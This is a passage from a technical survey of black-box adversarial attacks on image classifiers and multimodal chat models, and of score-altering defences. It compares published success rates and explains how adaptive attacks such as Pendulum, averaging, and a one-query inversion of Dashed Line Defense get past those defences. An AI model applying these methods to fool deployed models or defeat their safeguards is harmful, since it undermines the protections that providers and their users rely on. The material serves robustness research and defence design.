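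The same work included a test on Clarifai's commercial service, whose model, training data and list of labels were unknown to the attackers. Of 100 targeted examples prepared on one network, 2% received a label close to the target, compared with 18% of 100 examples prepared on four networks. Many of the failures still misled the service, since 76% of the second group received labels unrelated to the true content. The researchers judged which labels counted as close or unrelated, so the percentages are partly subjective. The changes to the images were also large. In the tests between networks, the examples prepared on four networks differed from the originals by a root-mean-square average of about 30 brightness levels out of 255.

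Transfer methods have improved since. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared untargeted attacks that all used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with 1,000 images and an $L_\infty$ bound of 16/255:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, a basic iterative gradient attack | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
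| MI-FGSM, which adds momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| GRA, a later gradient method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

The basic attack fooled the surrogate on nearly every image but rarely fooled ViT, a network with a very different design. GRA used the same surrogate and no feedback from the target, yet it fooled ViT on six times as many images. A defender who had tested only the basic attack would have mistaken the attack's weakness for robustness in ViT.

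Zhang and colleagues showed, with untargeted examples prepared on CLIP models, that large commercial models that answer in text are also vulnerable. For targeted attacks, a 2025 paper cited in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, report that their targeted attack did better than earlier transfer attacks on both public and commercial models. They also say that the earlier attacks had limited success against advanced commercial models, so a rate of over 90% may not be typical. Their attack changes an image until several public image encoders represent it much like a chosen target image.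 It matches both the whole images and groups of small patches, giving less weight to patches that have no good counterpart. It optimises over copies with different brightness and colour balance to avoid relying on the quirks of one encoder.

The difference between 18% on Clarifai and over 90% on the GPT models is only a rough measure of progress. For an attack on Clarifai to succeed, the list of labels had to include something close to the target class, while a chat model writes a free description that someone then has to compare with the target image. The attacks also used different images and different limits on how much an image could be changed. But both prepared their images without any response from the target, so withholding scores would not have weakened either.

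Transfer hasn't become easier against every new model. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested altered pairs of images and captions by asking models whether each pair matched. An attack called SGA, with one public model as its surrogate, succeeded on 69.0% of pairs against GPT-4.1 nano and 68.6% against GPT-4.1 mini, but only 32.9% against GPT-5 nano and 47.4% against GPT-5 mini. SGA uses no feedback from the target, so a lack of scores can't explain why the newer models were harder to fool.

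### Combining a surrogate with queries

When a transferred example fails, the attacker can still use it as a starting point. Suya and colleagues tested this in 2019. For each image, they prepared a candidate on several surrogate models and submitted it to the target. If it failed, they started a score-based query attack from it, keeping the perturbation bound centred on the original image. They used NES and AutoZOOM, which both estimate gradients.

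Attacks on the ordinary models were targeted at the least likely class, and those on adversarially trained models were untargeted.

| Target model | Query attack | Transfer alone | Queries per success from the original | Queries per success from the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 |
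| MNIST, adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 3.1% | 50,102 | 49,776 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 |

On the ordinary MNIST model, the number of queries fell by more than four fifths. Part of the reduction came from candidates that worked at once, but failed candidates helped too. Even without the immediate successes, the average fell from 3,248 queries to 770. On ImageNet, where almost no candidate worked at once, the number of queries fell by 23%.

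Ordinary surrogates helped very little against the adversarially trained models. Adversarially trained surrogates did better. On CIFAR-10, they raised the direct transfer rate from 10.1% to 40.7% and the query savings from 3.8% to 20.5%.

Suya and colleagues also retrained the surrogates on labels collected during the attack. This reduced the average number of queries from 282 to 194 on MNIST but raised it from 276 to 459 on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the attack's images were too similar to one another to be good training data.

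All of these query attacks received full scores. The authors expected surrogates to help label-only attackers as well, and Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, later tested this with an attack called SQBA:

1. Use the surrogate's gradient to make a first adversarial example, then run a binary search towards the original image to reach the target's decision boundary.
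2. Compute the surrogate's gradients at several points between the original and the surrogate's own adversarial example. These gradients point in different directions.
3. Try a step along each one, and keep the step that ends closest to the original while the target still misclassifies the image.
4. Return to the boundary with another binary search and repeat.
5. When the surrogate's directions stop helping, switch to HopSkipJump's estimate from random directions, with about a tenth as many copies per step.

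Park and colleagues compared SQBA with four other label-only attacks: HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, the Boundary Attack and Biased-BA, a version of the Boundary Attack that, like SQBA, uses a surrogate. The attacks were untargeted, and the $L_2$ norm of the change could be at most a tenth of the image's. Each pair of figures in the table gives SQBA's success rate with the better of two surrogates, then the best rate among the other four attacks.

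| Target model | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 38.4% / 8.5% | 52.1% / 10.5% | 82.0% / 60.5% |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 72.0% / 26.8% | 83.6% / 32.0% | 97.6% / 85.6% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | 33.8% / 5.5% | 38.2% / 7.5% | 55.2% / 24.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65.5% / 11.4% | 69.2% / 13.6% | 80.9% / 40.8% |

Park and colleagues describe the gain at 100 and 250 queries as roughly fivefold, but the ratios range from 2.6 on MobileNet-V2 to 6.1 on EfficientNet-b3. By 1,000 queries, they fall to between 1.1 and 2.2. Three of the four other attacks had no surrogate, so the comparison mostly measures how much a surrogate helps an attacker who sees only labels.

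The starting point probably accounts for much of that value. Biased-BA also used a surrogate but started from random noise, and with 100 queries it succeeded on only 6.3% of images against VGG-16. With the same number of queries, SQBA reached about four fifths of its final success rate on VGG-16. The paper doesn't report results for the transferred starting points alone, which would have shown how much the labels added.

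Adversarial training removed most of SQBA's advantage. With 1,000 queries, SQBA succeeded on 22.5% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-18, compared with 22.1% for HopSkipJump. On MobileNet-V2, the rates were 31.9% and 27.6%.

Hybrid attacks also exist for models that return only text. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes a transfer attack guided by the target's responses. In one example, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, queried through their ordinary web interfaces, described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. Such examples show that the attack can work on current models, but not how often it does.

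The second premise fails for ordinary image classifiers because an attacker can download similar models. It is closer to true for models trained to resist attack, and for tasks where no similar public model exists and the inputs are too complex for an attacker to train a surrogate from labels. The provider can't count on either condition lasting, since someone else may publish a suitable surrogate.

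### Can attackers rebuild the scores?

The third premise is correct in a narrow sense for a classifier that always returns the same label for the same input, because an attacker can't infer the scale of the logits from labels alone.

Real services that withhold scores often still give attackers other useful feedback. An attacker can use logit bias to recover hidden probabilities, estimate them from repeated answers when sampling is random, or ask a chat model to compare two inputs. A provider can remove logit bias or make sampling deterministic, but it can hardly stop a general-purpose chat model from answering questions about its input.

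The premise also protects something the attacker may not need, since label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump never recover a probability.

### Are the extra queries too expensive?

Early label-only attacks could take millions of queries per image, so the fourth premise once seemed very well supported. Newer attacks and surrogate models have greatly reduced that number, but targeted attacks can still need tens of thousands. An operator has a good chance of noticing thousands of near-identical images from one account.

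The average number of queries per image overstates how many an attacker needs when they can choose what to attack. A spammer, for example, doesn't care which of a thousand messages gets through. In Suya and colleagues' ImageNet test, the easiest tenth of the images took an average of 1,522 queries each, compared with 14,828 across all images.

They also found that surrogates can identify in advance which images are easy to attack. They ranked 1,000 images by how many surrogates the attack fooled and how few gradient steps this took, then submitted one candidate for each image in that order. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, they needed an average of 20.4 queries to find ten adversarial examples, compared with 100.8 in random order. This stage needs only labels, since the attacker only checks whether each candidate worked. Submitting twenty different images would also look much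 less suspicious than submitting thousands of versions of the same image.

The premise is strongest for an attacker who has no good surrogate model and must make a specific input produce a specific answer. Papernot and colleagues note that attackers can divide their queries among several accounts, so per-account limits may not be enough.

### What honest users do with scores

Someone chatting with an assistant will rarely miss token probabilities, but a business that uses a classifier to make automatic decisions may need its scores for several purposes.

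**Setting thresholds.** Suppose a website screens posts and considers missing a harmful post nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that a post is harmful, the website should block the post when $9p > 1 - p$, or $p > 0.1$. But a two-class service that returns only the more likely label calls a post harmful only when $p > 0.5$. A website relying on that label lets through posts with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.5, which it should block.

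Scores let the website send uncertain cases to people. It might block posts that score above 0.9, publish those below 0.05 and have moderators read the rest. With labels alone, it can't tell which labels are uncertain, so moderators have to read every post or a random sample.

**Checking calibration.** If a model gives 1,000 inputs a probability of about 0.8, it should be right on about 800 of them. A customer who has the scores can check this on their own data and correct for overconfidence. With only the predicted labels, they can measure just the overall error rate.

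Scores help customers audit a model's errors. A wrong label with a score of 0.51 may only reflect a blurry photograph, but a wrong label with a score of 0.99 on a clear photograph suggests a more serious fault, such as mislabelled training data. If scores start to fall, a customer can also notice that the inputs have changed before many labels are wrong.

A provider can meet some of these needs without returning a score for each query. Calibration checks and audits can use reports that arrive days later, which are of little use to an attacker who needs an answer before choosing the next change. The provider could also apply the thresholds itself and return "block", "publish" or "review". Three labels give an attacker somewhat more feedback than two would, because an input moving from "block" to "review" reveals progress before the attack succeeds.

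Letting customers choose a threshold with each request would be a mistake. An attacker could submit the same input with different thresholds and use binary search to find its score to within 0.001 in ten queries.

The website can receive scores and show its users only whether their post appeared. This protects the website from a user who has no other access to the classifier, but not from one who opens an account with the same provider. The premise that honest users lose little when scores are withheld is false for businesses like this, unless the provider offers a substitute.

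### More expensive or more robust?

Whether a model is robust doesn't depend on what the service returns. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$\Pr\left[C(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon\right]$$

This formula depends on the model only through $C$, the function that assigns the label. A service that stops returning scores still computes the same $C$, so the same adversarial examples exist. Withholding scores can change only how many of them an attacker finds within a given budget.

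Withholding scores can be worthwhile because it can make attacks more expensive. If an attack on a spam filter costs more than the spammer earns, the existence of adversarial examples matters little. But this protection depends on prices, on the attacker's surrogate models and on the weights staying secret, and it disappears when someone publishes a better attack.

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the difference with defensive distillation, a training method that makes a model's gradients very small near its training examples. A one-step gradient attack on the distilled model largely failed. The same attack on a surrogate trained from the distilled model's labels produced examples that fooled the distilled model, which showed that the defence had hidden the direction of the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

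They also trained MNIST models on adversarial examples of two sizes and attacked each model with changes of up to 0.3:

| Size of change used in training | Gradient attack on the model itself | Attack from a surrogate trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |

On the first model, the attacker who had only labels did almost four times as well as the one with full access, because the direct gradient attack was weak. On the second, both attacks failed almost completely. Training with larger changes had altered the labels the model gives to changed images, and this benefit doesn't depend on hiding anything. (Both attacks took a single gradient step, so a stronger attack could still succeed more often.)

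### Testing behind a restricted interface

Testing a model only through the interface the public will use can badly overstate its robustness, even though real attackers will face the same interface. Such a test measures only the effort required by the attacks the developer tries. In Park and colleagues' test on VGG-16, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 9.0% of images with 1,000 queries, so a developer who had used only that attack might have concluded that 91% of images were safe. SQBA succeeded on 80.9% while receiving the same labels and working under the same query budget and limit on the change to each image.

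The developer already has the weights and could have run a gradient attack, which would probably have exposed the weakness quickly. Restricting the test to labels makes the developer's search harder without making the model more robust.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and others, gives the best-known guidelines for robustness tests. It advises researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and can do, and to run attacks until the results stop improving. The 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues says that the guidelines are written for tests with full access to the model, but that both recommendations also apply to black-box attacks. Park and colleagues cite the guidelines on the importance of including black-box attacks, which can catch defences that only mask their gradients.

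The survey adds that researchers should give every attack they compare the same resources. One published attack had looked better than an older one only because the older one ran without surrogates. The same mistake can make a defence look better than it is. If a developer tests an interface without giving the attacker public surrogates, the result applies only to attackers who don't use them.

A developer should therefore report two results separately. The first is the model's accuracy under the strongest attacks that full access allows, along with score-based and transfer attacks in case its gradients are misleading. The second is the number of queries an attack takes through the public interface, which the developer should measure again whenever the interface changes. For example, testing gpt-6-luna through chat alone would have missed the easier attack through its Decisions interface.

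## Returning altered scores

A provider whose customers need scores can keep returning them but alter them first. The aim is to keep the label and roughly the right confidence, while making the score a poor guide to whether an attacker's last change helped. Defenders have tried three ways of doing this:

- Random noise in the input or in the network's hidden layers makes the scores vary from query to query, and sometimes changes the label.
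- Random changes to the finished scores also make them vary. Multiplying all the logits by a random positive number keeps the label, while adding noise to them may not.
- Fixed changes to the finished scores follow a rule, so the same input always gets the same response.

Post-processing defences change a model's scores after it has computed them, either randomly or by a rule. A provider can add one to an existing model without retraining it.

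### Reversing the reported trend

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a fixed rule (AAA for short) that makes the margin appear to rise when it falls. For each query, the defence does the following:

1. Compute the margin $l$ between the two highest logits.
2. Divide the possible margins into intervals of width $\tau$, and find the centre of the one that contains $l$:

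$$c = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{l}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

3. Reflect the margin about that centre to get a target, $l' = c - \alpha(l - c)$.
4. Adjust the logits until their margin is close to $l'$ and the top probability is close to a calibrated value.

With the default settings, $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, the interval from 0 to 6 is centred at 3, so the target there is 6 minus the true margin. In the interval from 6 to 12, the target is 18 minus the true margin.

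| True margin | Target margin |
|---|---|
| 7 | 11 |
| 6.1 | 11.9 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 |

Suppose an attacker's image has a true margin of 5 and a reported margin of 1. Lowering the true margin to 4 raises the reported margin to 2, so the attacker discards that change. Raising the true margin to 5.5 lowers the reported margin to 0.5, so the attacker keeps that change. The attack drifts towards a true margin just under 6 and gets stuck there, further from a misclassification than when it began. Only a change large enough to cross into a lower interval, or to change the label, still looks like progress to the attacker.

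The reflection barely changes the top probability when a prediction is very confident. With two classes, a margin of 13 becomes 17, and the top probability stays above 99.999%. But a margin of 5 becomes 1, which lowers the top probability from 99.3% to 73.1%. The fourth step limits the worst of these distortions by balancing the target margin against the calibrated confidence.

Chen and colleagues ran Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 against a CIFAR-10 network. Without a defence, the attack reduced the network's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.09%. With AAA, accuracy under attack was 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained model. Accuracy with AAA had already fallen to 81.36% after the first 100 queries, and the remaining 2,400 lowered it by only 0.77 percentage points. This is consistent with the attack making a few lucky large changes and then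 getting stuck. On an ImageNet network with a bound of 4/255, AAA raised accuracy under attack from 9.25% to 62.51%.

AAA left accuracy on unaltered images essentially unchanged. It also reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10. The fourth step reduces this error by correcting the model's usual overconfidence. Because the error is averaged over many images, individual scores can still be far off.

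### Attackers who change direction

An attacker who knows about the reflection can look for changes that raise the reported margin. When Chen and colleagues tested this attack themselves, it reduced accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31% with 100 queries.

They responded with a second version, AAA-sine, in which the reported margin follows a wave. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the reported one falls to about 0.2, rises to about 5.8, then falls to 0. Accuracy stayed above 76% whether the attacker followed the reported margin down, up or in both directions. They also argued that real attackers would not know which defence they faced and would need many queries to find out.

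Two groups defeated the wave in 2026 with nearly the same idea. The attacker minimises the reported margin until progress stops, then maximises it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, call this the Pendulum attack. Against AAA-sine on a CIFAR-10 network, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks averaged 2,946 queries instead of 115, probably because maximising from the bottom of a wave can raise the true margin as easily as lower it. The 100 queries in the original test were far too few to reveal the weakness.

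### Dashed Line Defense

The other group, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, designed a replacement that is meant to stop both minimising and maximising. It also divides the margin into intervals of width $\tau$, but cuts each interval into many narrow stripes that alternate between two rules. If $b$ is the bottom of the interval and $r = l - b$ is the height above it, the reported margin is

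$$b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \quad \text{or} \quad b + h\tau - h\,r$$

With their settings of $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, each stripe is 0.12 wide. Here is what happens as the true margin falls from 5:

| True margin | Rule | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | lower | 0.30 |
| 4.90 | upper | 5.23 |
| 4.75 | lower | 0.38 |
| 4.65 | upper | 5.06 |

An attacker who is minimising and has reached 0.30 will reject every further improvement within the interval, because the value returned for each one is higher. An attacker who is maximising and has reached 5.23 will also reject every further improvement within the interval, because the returned values are all lower.

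Fu and colleagues prove that ordinary minimisation almost never succeeds against a randomised version of this defence, even with unlimited queries, provided that the steps are small and the starting margin is at least $\tau$. If each step changes the true margin by less than 0.5 and the two rules are equally likely, the chance of success is at most $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.05%. In their experiments, however, Square Attack succeeded on over a quarter of images against the same defence.

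The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that the model classified correctly, an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Fu and colleagues ran the standard Square Attack and three adaptive versions. One reverses direction when it gets stuck, one accepts half of all apparently worse changes, and one uses simulated annealing, which accepts many worse changes early on and fewer later. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under each attack.

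| Defence | Ordinary | Reversing | Accepting half | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 5.9% | 36.4% | 58.1% |
| Input noise | 53.3% | 55.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |
| AAA, reflection | 73.4% | 22.2% | 70.8% | 61.9% |
| AAA-sine | 52.4% | 36.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 72.3% | 71.9% | 64.8% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest accuracy under its worst-case attack, at 60.9%, and the pattern was the same on two other networks. But this figure comes from the annealing attack, which left 58.1% of images correctly classified even with no defence. At its starting temperature of 25, that attack has about a 79% chance of accepting a change that raises the loss by 6, so early on it hardly uses the scores. The 60.9% is the share of images that survive a nearly blind search, and is little guide to how the defence would perform against an attack built to defeat it.

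Such an attack looks easy to build. The lower rule always reports a value between $b$ and $b + 1.8$, and the upper rule always reports one between $b + 1.8$ and $b + 6$. The reported margin therefore shows which rule produced it, and an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can solve for the true margin from one query. A report of 0.30 is below 1.8, so the true margin is $(1.8 - 0.30)/0.3 = 5$. A report of 5.23 is above 1.8, which gives $(5.23 - 1.8)/0.7 = 4.9$. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker can't tell the rules apart, but they didn't test this attack. An attacker who didn't know the settings would have to estimate them first, and coarse rounding of the scores could blur the calculation.

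The defence preserves the label, but its paper does not report calibration error. The defence can move a reported margin by almost 6, as AAA can, and it has no step that corrects the confidence afterwards.

### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling multiplies each query's logits by a new random number $m$. Dashtbani and colleagues drew $m$ uniformly from either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. Because $m$ is positive, the order of the classes never changes.

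In the cat example, a brighter pixel lowered the margin from 0.5 to 0.3. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, the reported margin could be from 0.25 to 5 before the change and from 0.15 to 3 after it. An attacker who queried each image once would see the margin increase 28% of the time and discard the change.

The damage grows as the attack goes on. Suppose an attack stores the lowest margin it has seen, and the true margin hasn't changed after 100 queries. The record then comes from the query that drew the smallest $m$, and a new image with the same true margin has only a 1 in 101 chance of beating it. Even an image with a lower true margin will usually look worse than the record.

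With 10,000 queries and an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05, the wider range reduced success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 as follows:

| Attack | No defence | Random Logit Scaling (0.5 to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 21.4% |
| NES | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 27.5% |
| ZO-signSGD, another gradient-estimation attack | 79.2% | 48.5% |

When Square Attack succeeded against the defended model, it took an average of 14 queries, compared with 74 on the undefended model. Most attempts either succeeded almost immediately or failed.

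The model's accuracy doesn't change, but its scores become much less informative. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.53% accuracy, the wider range raised the calibration error from 2.68% to 4.48%, and the narrower range raised it to 4.01%. If the network assigned 100% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would equal its error rate of 4.47%. The wider range nearly matches this because multiplying logits by several hundred pushes almost every top probability to 100%, so the customer receives little more than a label.

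### When averaging works

An attacker can try to remove random changes by sending the same input $k$ times and averaging the responses. If the noise in each response has standard deviation $\sigma$ and is independent of the rest, the noise in the average is only $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. To recognise a true change of $\Delta$ about 98% of the time, the attacker needs roughly

$$k = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

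copies of each image. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, that is 32 copies. If the change is half as large, it is 128.

Averaging also works only if the average response rises and falls with the true margin. It does for Random Logit Scaling, because the average reported margin is the true margin times the average of $m$. Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging against their own defence and three others on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The last three columns give Square Attack's success rate when it queries each candidate image 1, 10 or 50 times.

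| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Calibration error | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise (0.02) | 3.44 | 4.5% | 57.0% | 74.2% | 91.4% |
| Hidden-layer noise | 0.64 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| Logit noise | 0.44 | 2.6% | 56.5% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 4.0% | 40.5% | 55.5% | 72.2% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 4.5% | 36.3% | 42.5% | 70.1% |

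Random scaling resisted attacks best, but averaging still roughly doubled their success rate against the wider scaling range. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that an attacker could remove the randomness with enough repeated queries.

The attacker may not need to repeat queries. All the logits share the same $m$, so it cancels when the attacker divides one gap by another. In the cat example, the gap between "cat" and "dog" divided by the gap between "cat" and "car" is $0.5/3.0 = 0.167$ before the change and $0.3/2.9 = 0.103$ after it. The ratio reaches zero exactly when "cat" and "dog" tie. This calculation requires only the scaled logits, which Dashtbani and colleagues assume the service returns. If the service returned only probabilities, the smaller ones would often round to zero because of the logits' wider range, and the calculation would fail. The paper's adaptive tests cover only averaging.

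Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version of their defence over the random one because repeating a query doesn't help an attacker against a fixed rule. Against the random version, an attacker can repeat a query until both possible values have appeared, then always use the higher one, which falls whenever the true margin falls. Fu and colleagues say this takes five queries on average when the two rules are equally likely, but it takes three, because the first query gives one value and the other takes an average of two more.

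A provider could also make a random defence give the same response to the same input, for instance by deriving $m$ from the image. The attacker would then change one pixel by one brightness level to get a new draw.

### Gradient Confusion

Gradient Confusion, by Javeri and colleagues, is a fixed rule that takes the model's own gradients into account. AAA changes the margin without regard to how the pixels affect it. Gradient Confusion instead tries to choose scores whose slope points the attacker the wrong way:

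1. Compute the scores, and how each logit would respond to a small change in each pixel.
2. From these, work out which changes would lower the gap between the two highest probabilities, and take the opposite direction as the target.
3. Search for a new list of probabilities whose gap appears to slope in the target direction. The absolute changes to the probabilities may add up to at most 0.5.
4. If another class now has the highest score, swap its score with that of the original top class.

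The third step is approximate because it assumes that the new probabilities depend on the pixels in the same way as the old ones.

With 1,000 queries per image and an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.4% to 30.7%, and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, it reduced Square Attack's rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA-sine reduced it more, to 26.7%. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't change, and each query took about 15% longer.

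The defence changed the scores more than any other defence tested. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes per image added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.28 for AAA. This means the defence moved an average of 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. The average of 0.58 is above the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the probabilities after the search. The main results do not include calibration error, but changes of this size would matter to a customer who sets thresholds on the scores.

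It is also unclear why the defence works. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees, compared with 8 to 10 for AAA. On ImageNet, many angles were near 50 degrees. But a small step along the implied gradient still lowers the attacker's loss if the angle is below 90 degrees, and at 50 degrees it achieves 64% of what a step in the true direction would. By their theorem on random search, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a very small change is about the angle divided by 180 degrees, which is 15% at 27 degrees and 28% at 50. Errors at that rate should slow an attack, not prevent two thirds of its successes. The service solves a new search problem for every query, so the reported scores may also jump between nearly identical images,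 which could trap an attack much as Dashed Line Defense does.

A second theorem, about attacks that estimate gradients, gives only an upper limit on how far the attacker remains from a flat point, so a defence that raises this limit hasn't necessarily slowed the attack. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to the theory behind an earlier input-noise defence.

Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. Averaging ten queries succeeded on 24.0% of images and Pendulum on 30.1%, both below plain Square Attack's 33.8%, so neither was a real test of the defence. Averaging could not help against a fixed rule, which returns the same score for the same input, so it wasted nine tenths of its queries. Both attacks did expose weaknesses in older defences. Pendulum raised the success rate against AAA-sine from 26.7% to 40.5%, and averaging reached 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling.

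### Why altered scores can't beat a label oracle

All of these post-processing defences except logit noise are built to preserve the label, which limits what they can achieve. Let $C(x)$ be the model's label for input $x$, and let $D(x)$ be the altered scores. If the defence always preserves the label, then for every $x$

$$\arg\max_i D(x)_i = C(x)$$

An attacker can therefore read the label off every response, so the altered scores are at least as strong an oracle as the label alone, and any label-only attack works on them unchanged. If $S_D(Q)$ is the success rate of the best possible attack on the defended model with $Q$ queries, and $S_{\text{label}}(Q)$ is that of the best attack on a label oracle, then

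$$S_D(Q) \geq S_{\text{label}}(Q)$$

The proof holds however the defence chooses its scores, even if the defence is random or secret. Altering the scores can never protect a model better than withholding them. The only possible advantage of altering them is that honest users get something useful, so the quality of the altered scores matters as much as the success rates.

Published results from label-only attacks suggest that altering scores gives far less robustness than reported. Random Logit Scaling limited Square Attack to a 48.5% success rate on ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries. ADBA-md, which needs only labels, succeeded on 99.3% of images against an undefended ResNet-50 with the same perturbation bound and query budget. Random Logit Scaling leaves the labels unchanged, so it would not have affected ADBA-md. The two tests used different images and possibly different weights, but that can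 hardly explain a 50-point gap.

The other defences would still be vulnerable to ADBA-md under the smaller query budgets used to test them. ADBA-md's successes took 686 queries on average, so at most 27% of them needed 2,500 or more. It therefore succeeded on at least 72% of images within the budget that Fu and colleagues allowed. Their strongest attack on Dashed Line Defense succeeded on 39%, though on a different network. Half of ADBA-md's successes took no more than 273 queries, well within the 1,000 that Javeri and colleagues allowed.

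The designers of these defences mostly concede that altering scores does not stop label-only attacks. Fu et al. write that their method "neither helps nor harms" against them. Chen et al. and Dashtbani et al. set label-only attacks aside because they take thousands of queries, while score-based attacks take dozens. That was a fair description of HopSkipJump, but it no longer holds for untargeted attacks. Altering scores is still a reasonable defence against targeted attacks, which need many queries when the attacker sees only labels.

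Adversarial examples prepared on a surrogate model also get past any defence that preserves the label. Chen and colleagues add that AutoAttack would overstate the accuracy of a model protected by AAA, a known problem with gradient masking.

### Disturbing the labels as well

A defence has to return some wrong labels to get below the limit. Ideally it would return them only near the decision boundary, where label-only attacks send most of their queries and honest users send few.

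Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add random noise to a network's hidden layers. Let $\nu$ be the variance of this noise and $\mu$ the variance of the attacker's random changes to the input. If the loss $L$ is linear nearby, the chance that a score-based attacker misjudges a change is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\nu}{\mu}}\;\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|}{\|\nabla_x L\|}\right)$$

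where $\nabla_h L$ and $\nabla_x L$ are the gradients with respect to the hidden layer and the input. When the noise and the attacker's change affect the loss equally, the chance is 25%. More noise pushes it towards 50%, where the response is worthless. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratio of the two gradients grows as an image moves towards an error, so the noise becomes more effective during the attack.

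The same noise flips labels close to the boundary. If it moves the margin 100 times as much as one of HopSkipJump's tiny changes does, each label is right only 50.4% of the time, and the attacker needs about 15,700 times as many copies for an equally good estimate. The attacker would have to use much larger changes instead.

This noise doesn't remove adversarial examples. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noisy model's average output equals the original model's output. If so, an attacker can recover the original scores by averaging the results of repeated queries. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, averaging over 50 queries per image raised Square Attack's success rate from 58.9% to 86.6%.

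The loss of accuracy varied considerably between networks. Hidden-layer noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 3.0 for VGG-16. The stronger of two levels of input noise lowered it by 0.5 to 4.0 points.

*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) limits the harm to honest users by altering only the answers to suspicious queries. A second, small network uses the model's scores to detect inputs that resemble those an attacker would send to estimate a gradient. For these inputs, the service randomly returns either the top label or the runner-up.

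Using a fair coin flip to choose which of the top two classes to return for a flagged query is a much more effective defense than adding ordinary noise. When labels are wrong half of the time, an attacker cannot estimate a gradient from any number of altered copies of an input. Repeating a flagged query reveals the top two classes but never which of them ranks first.

The accuracy lost is at most $(1-s)/2$, where $s$ is the accuracy of the detector. Guo and colleagues report a detector accuracy of at least 97%, which limits the loss to 1.5 percentage points. For a model with a 5% error rate, that could still mean 30% more errors. The extra errors would probably fall mostly on ambiguous images, because the detector uses only the scores, and a legitimate user's image with two nearly equal scores looks much like an attacker's query.

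Guo and colleagues tested PredCoin against the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and SignFlip, and report that it also withstood attackers who knew how it worked. But if an attacker finds an input that the detector flags but the model classifies correctly, the coin flip will make the service return the wrong label half of the time. A spammer who needs only one message to get through can resubmit it until it gets the wrong label.

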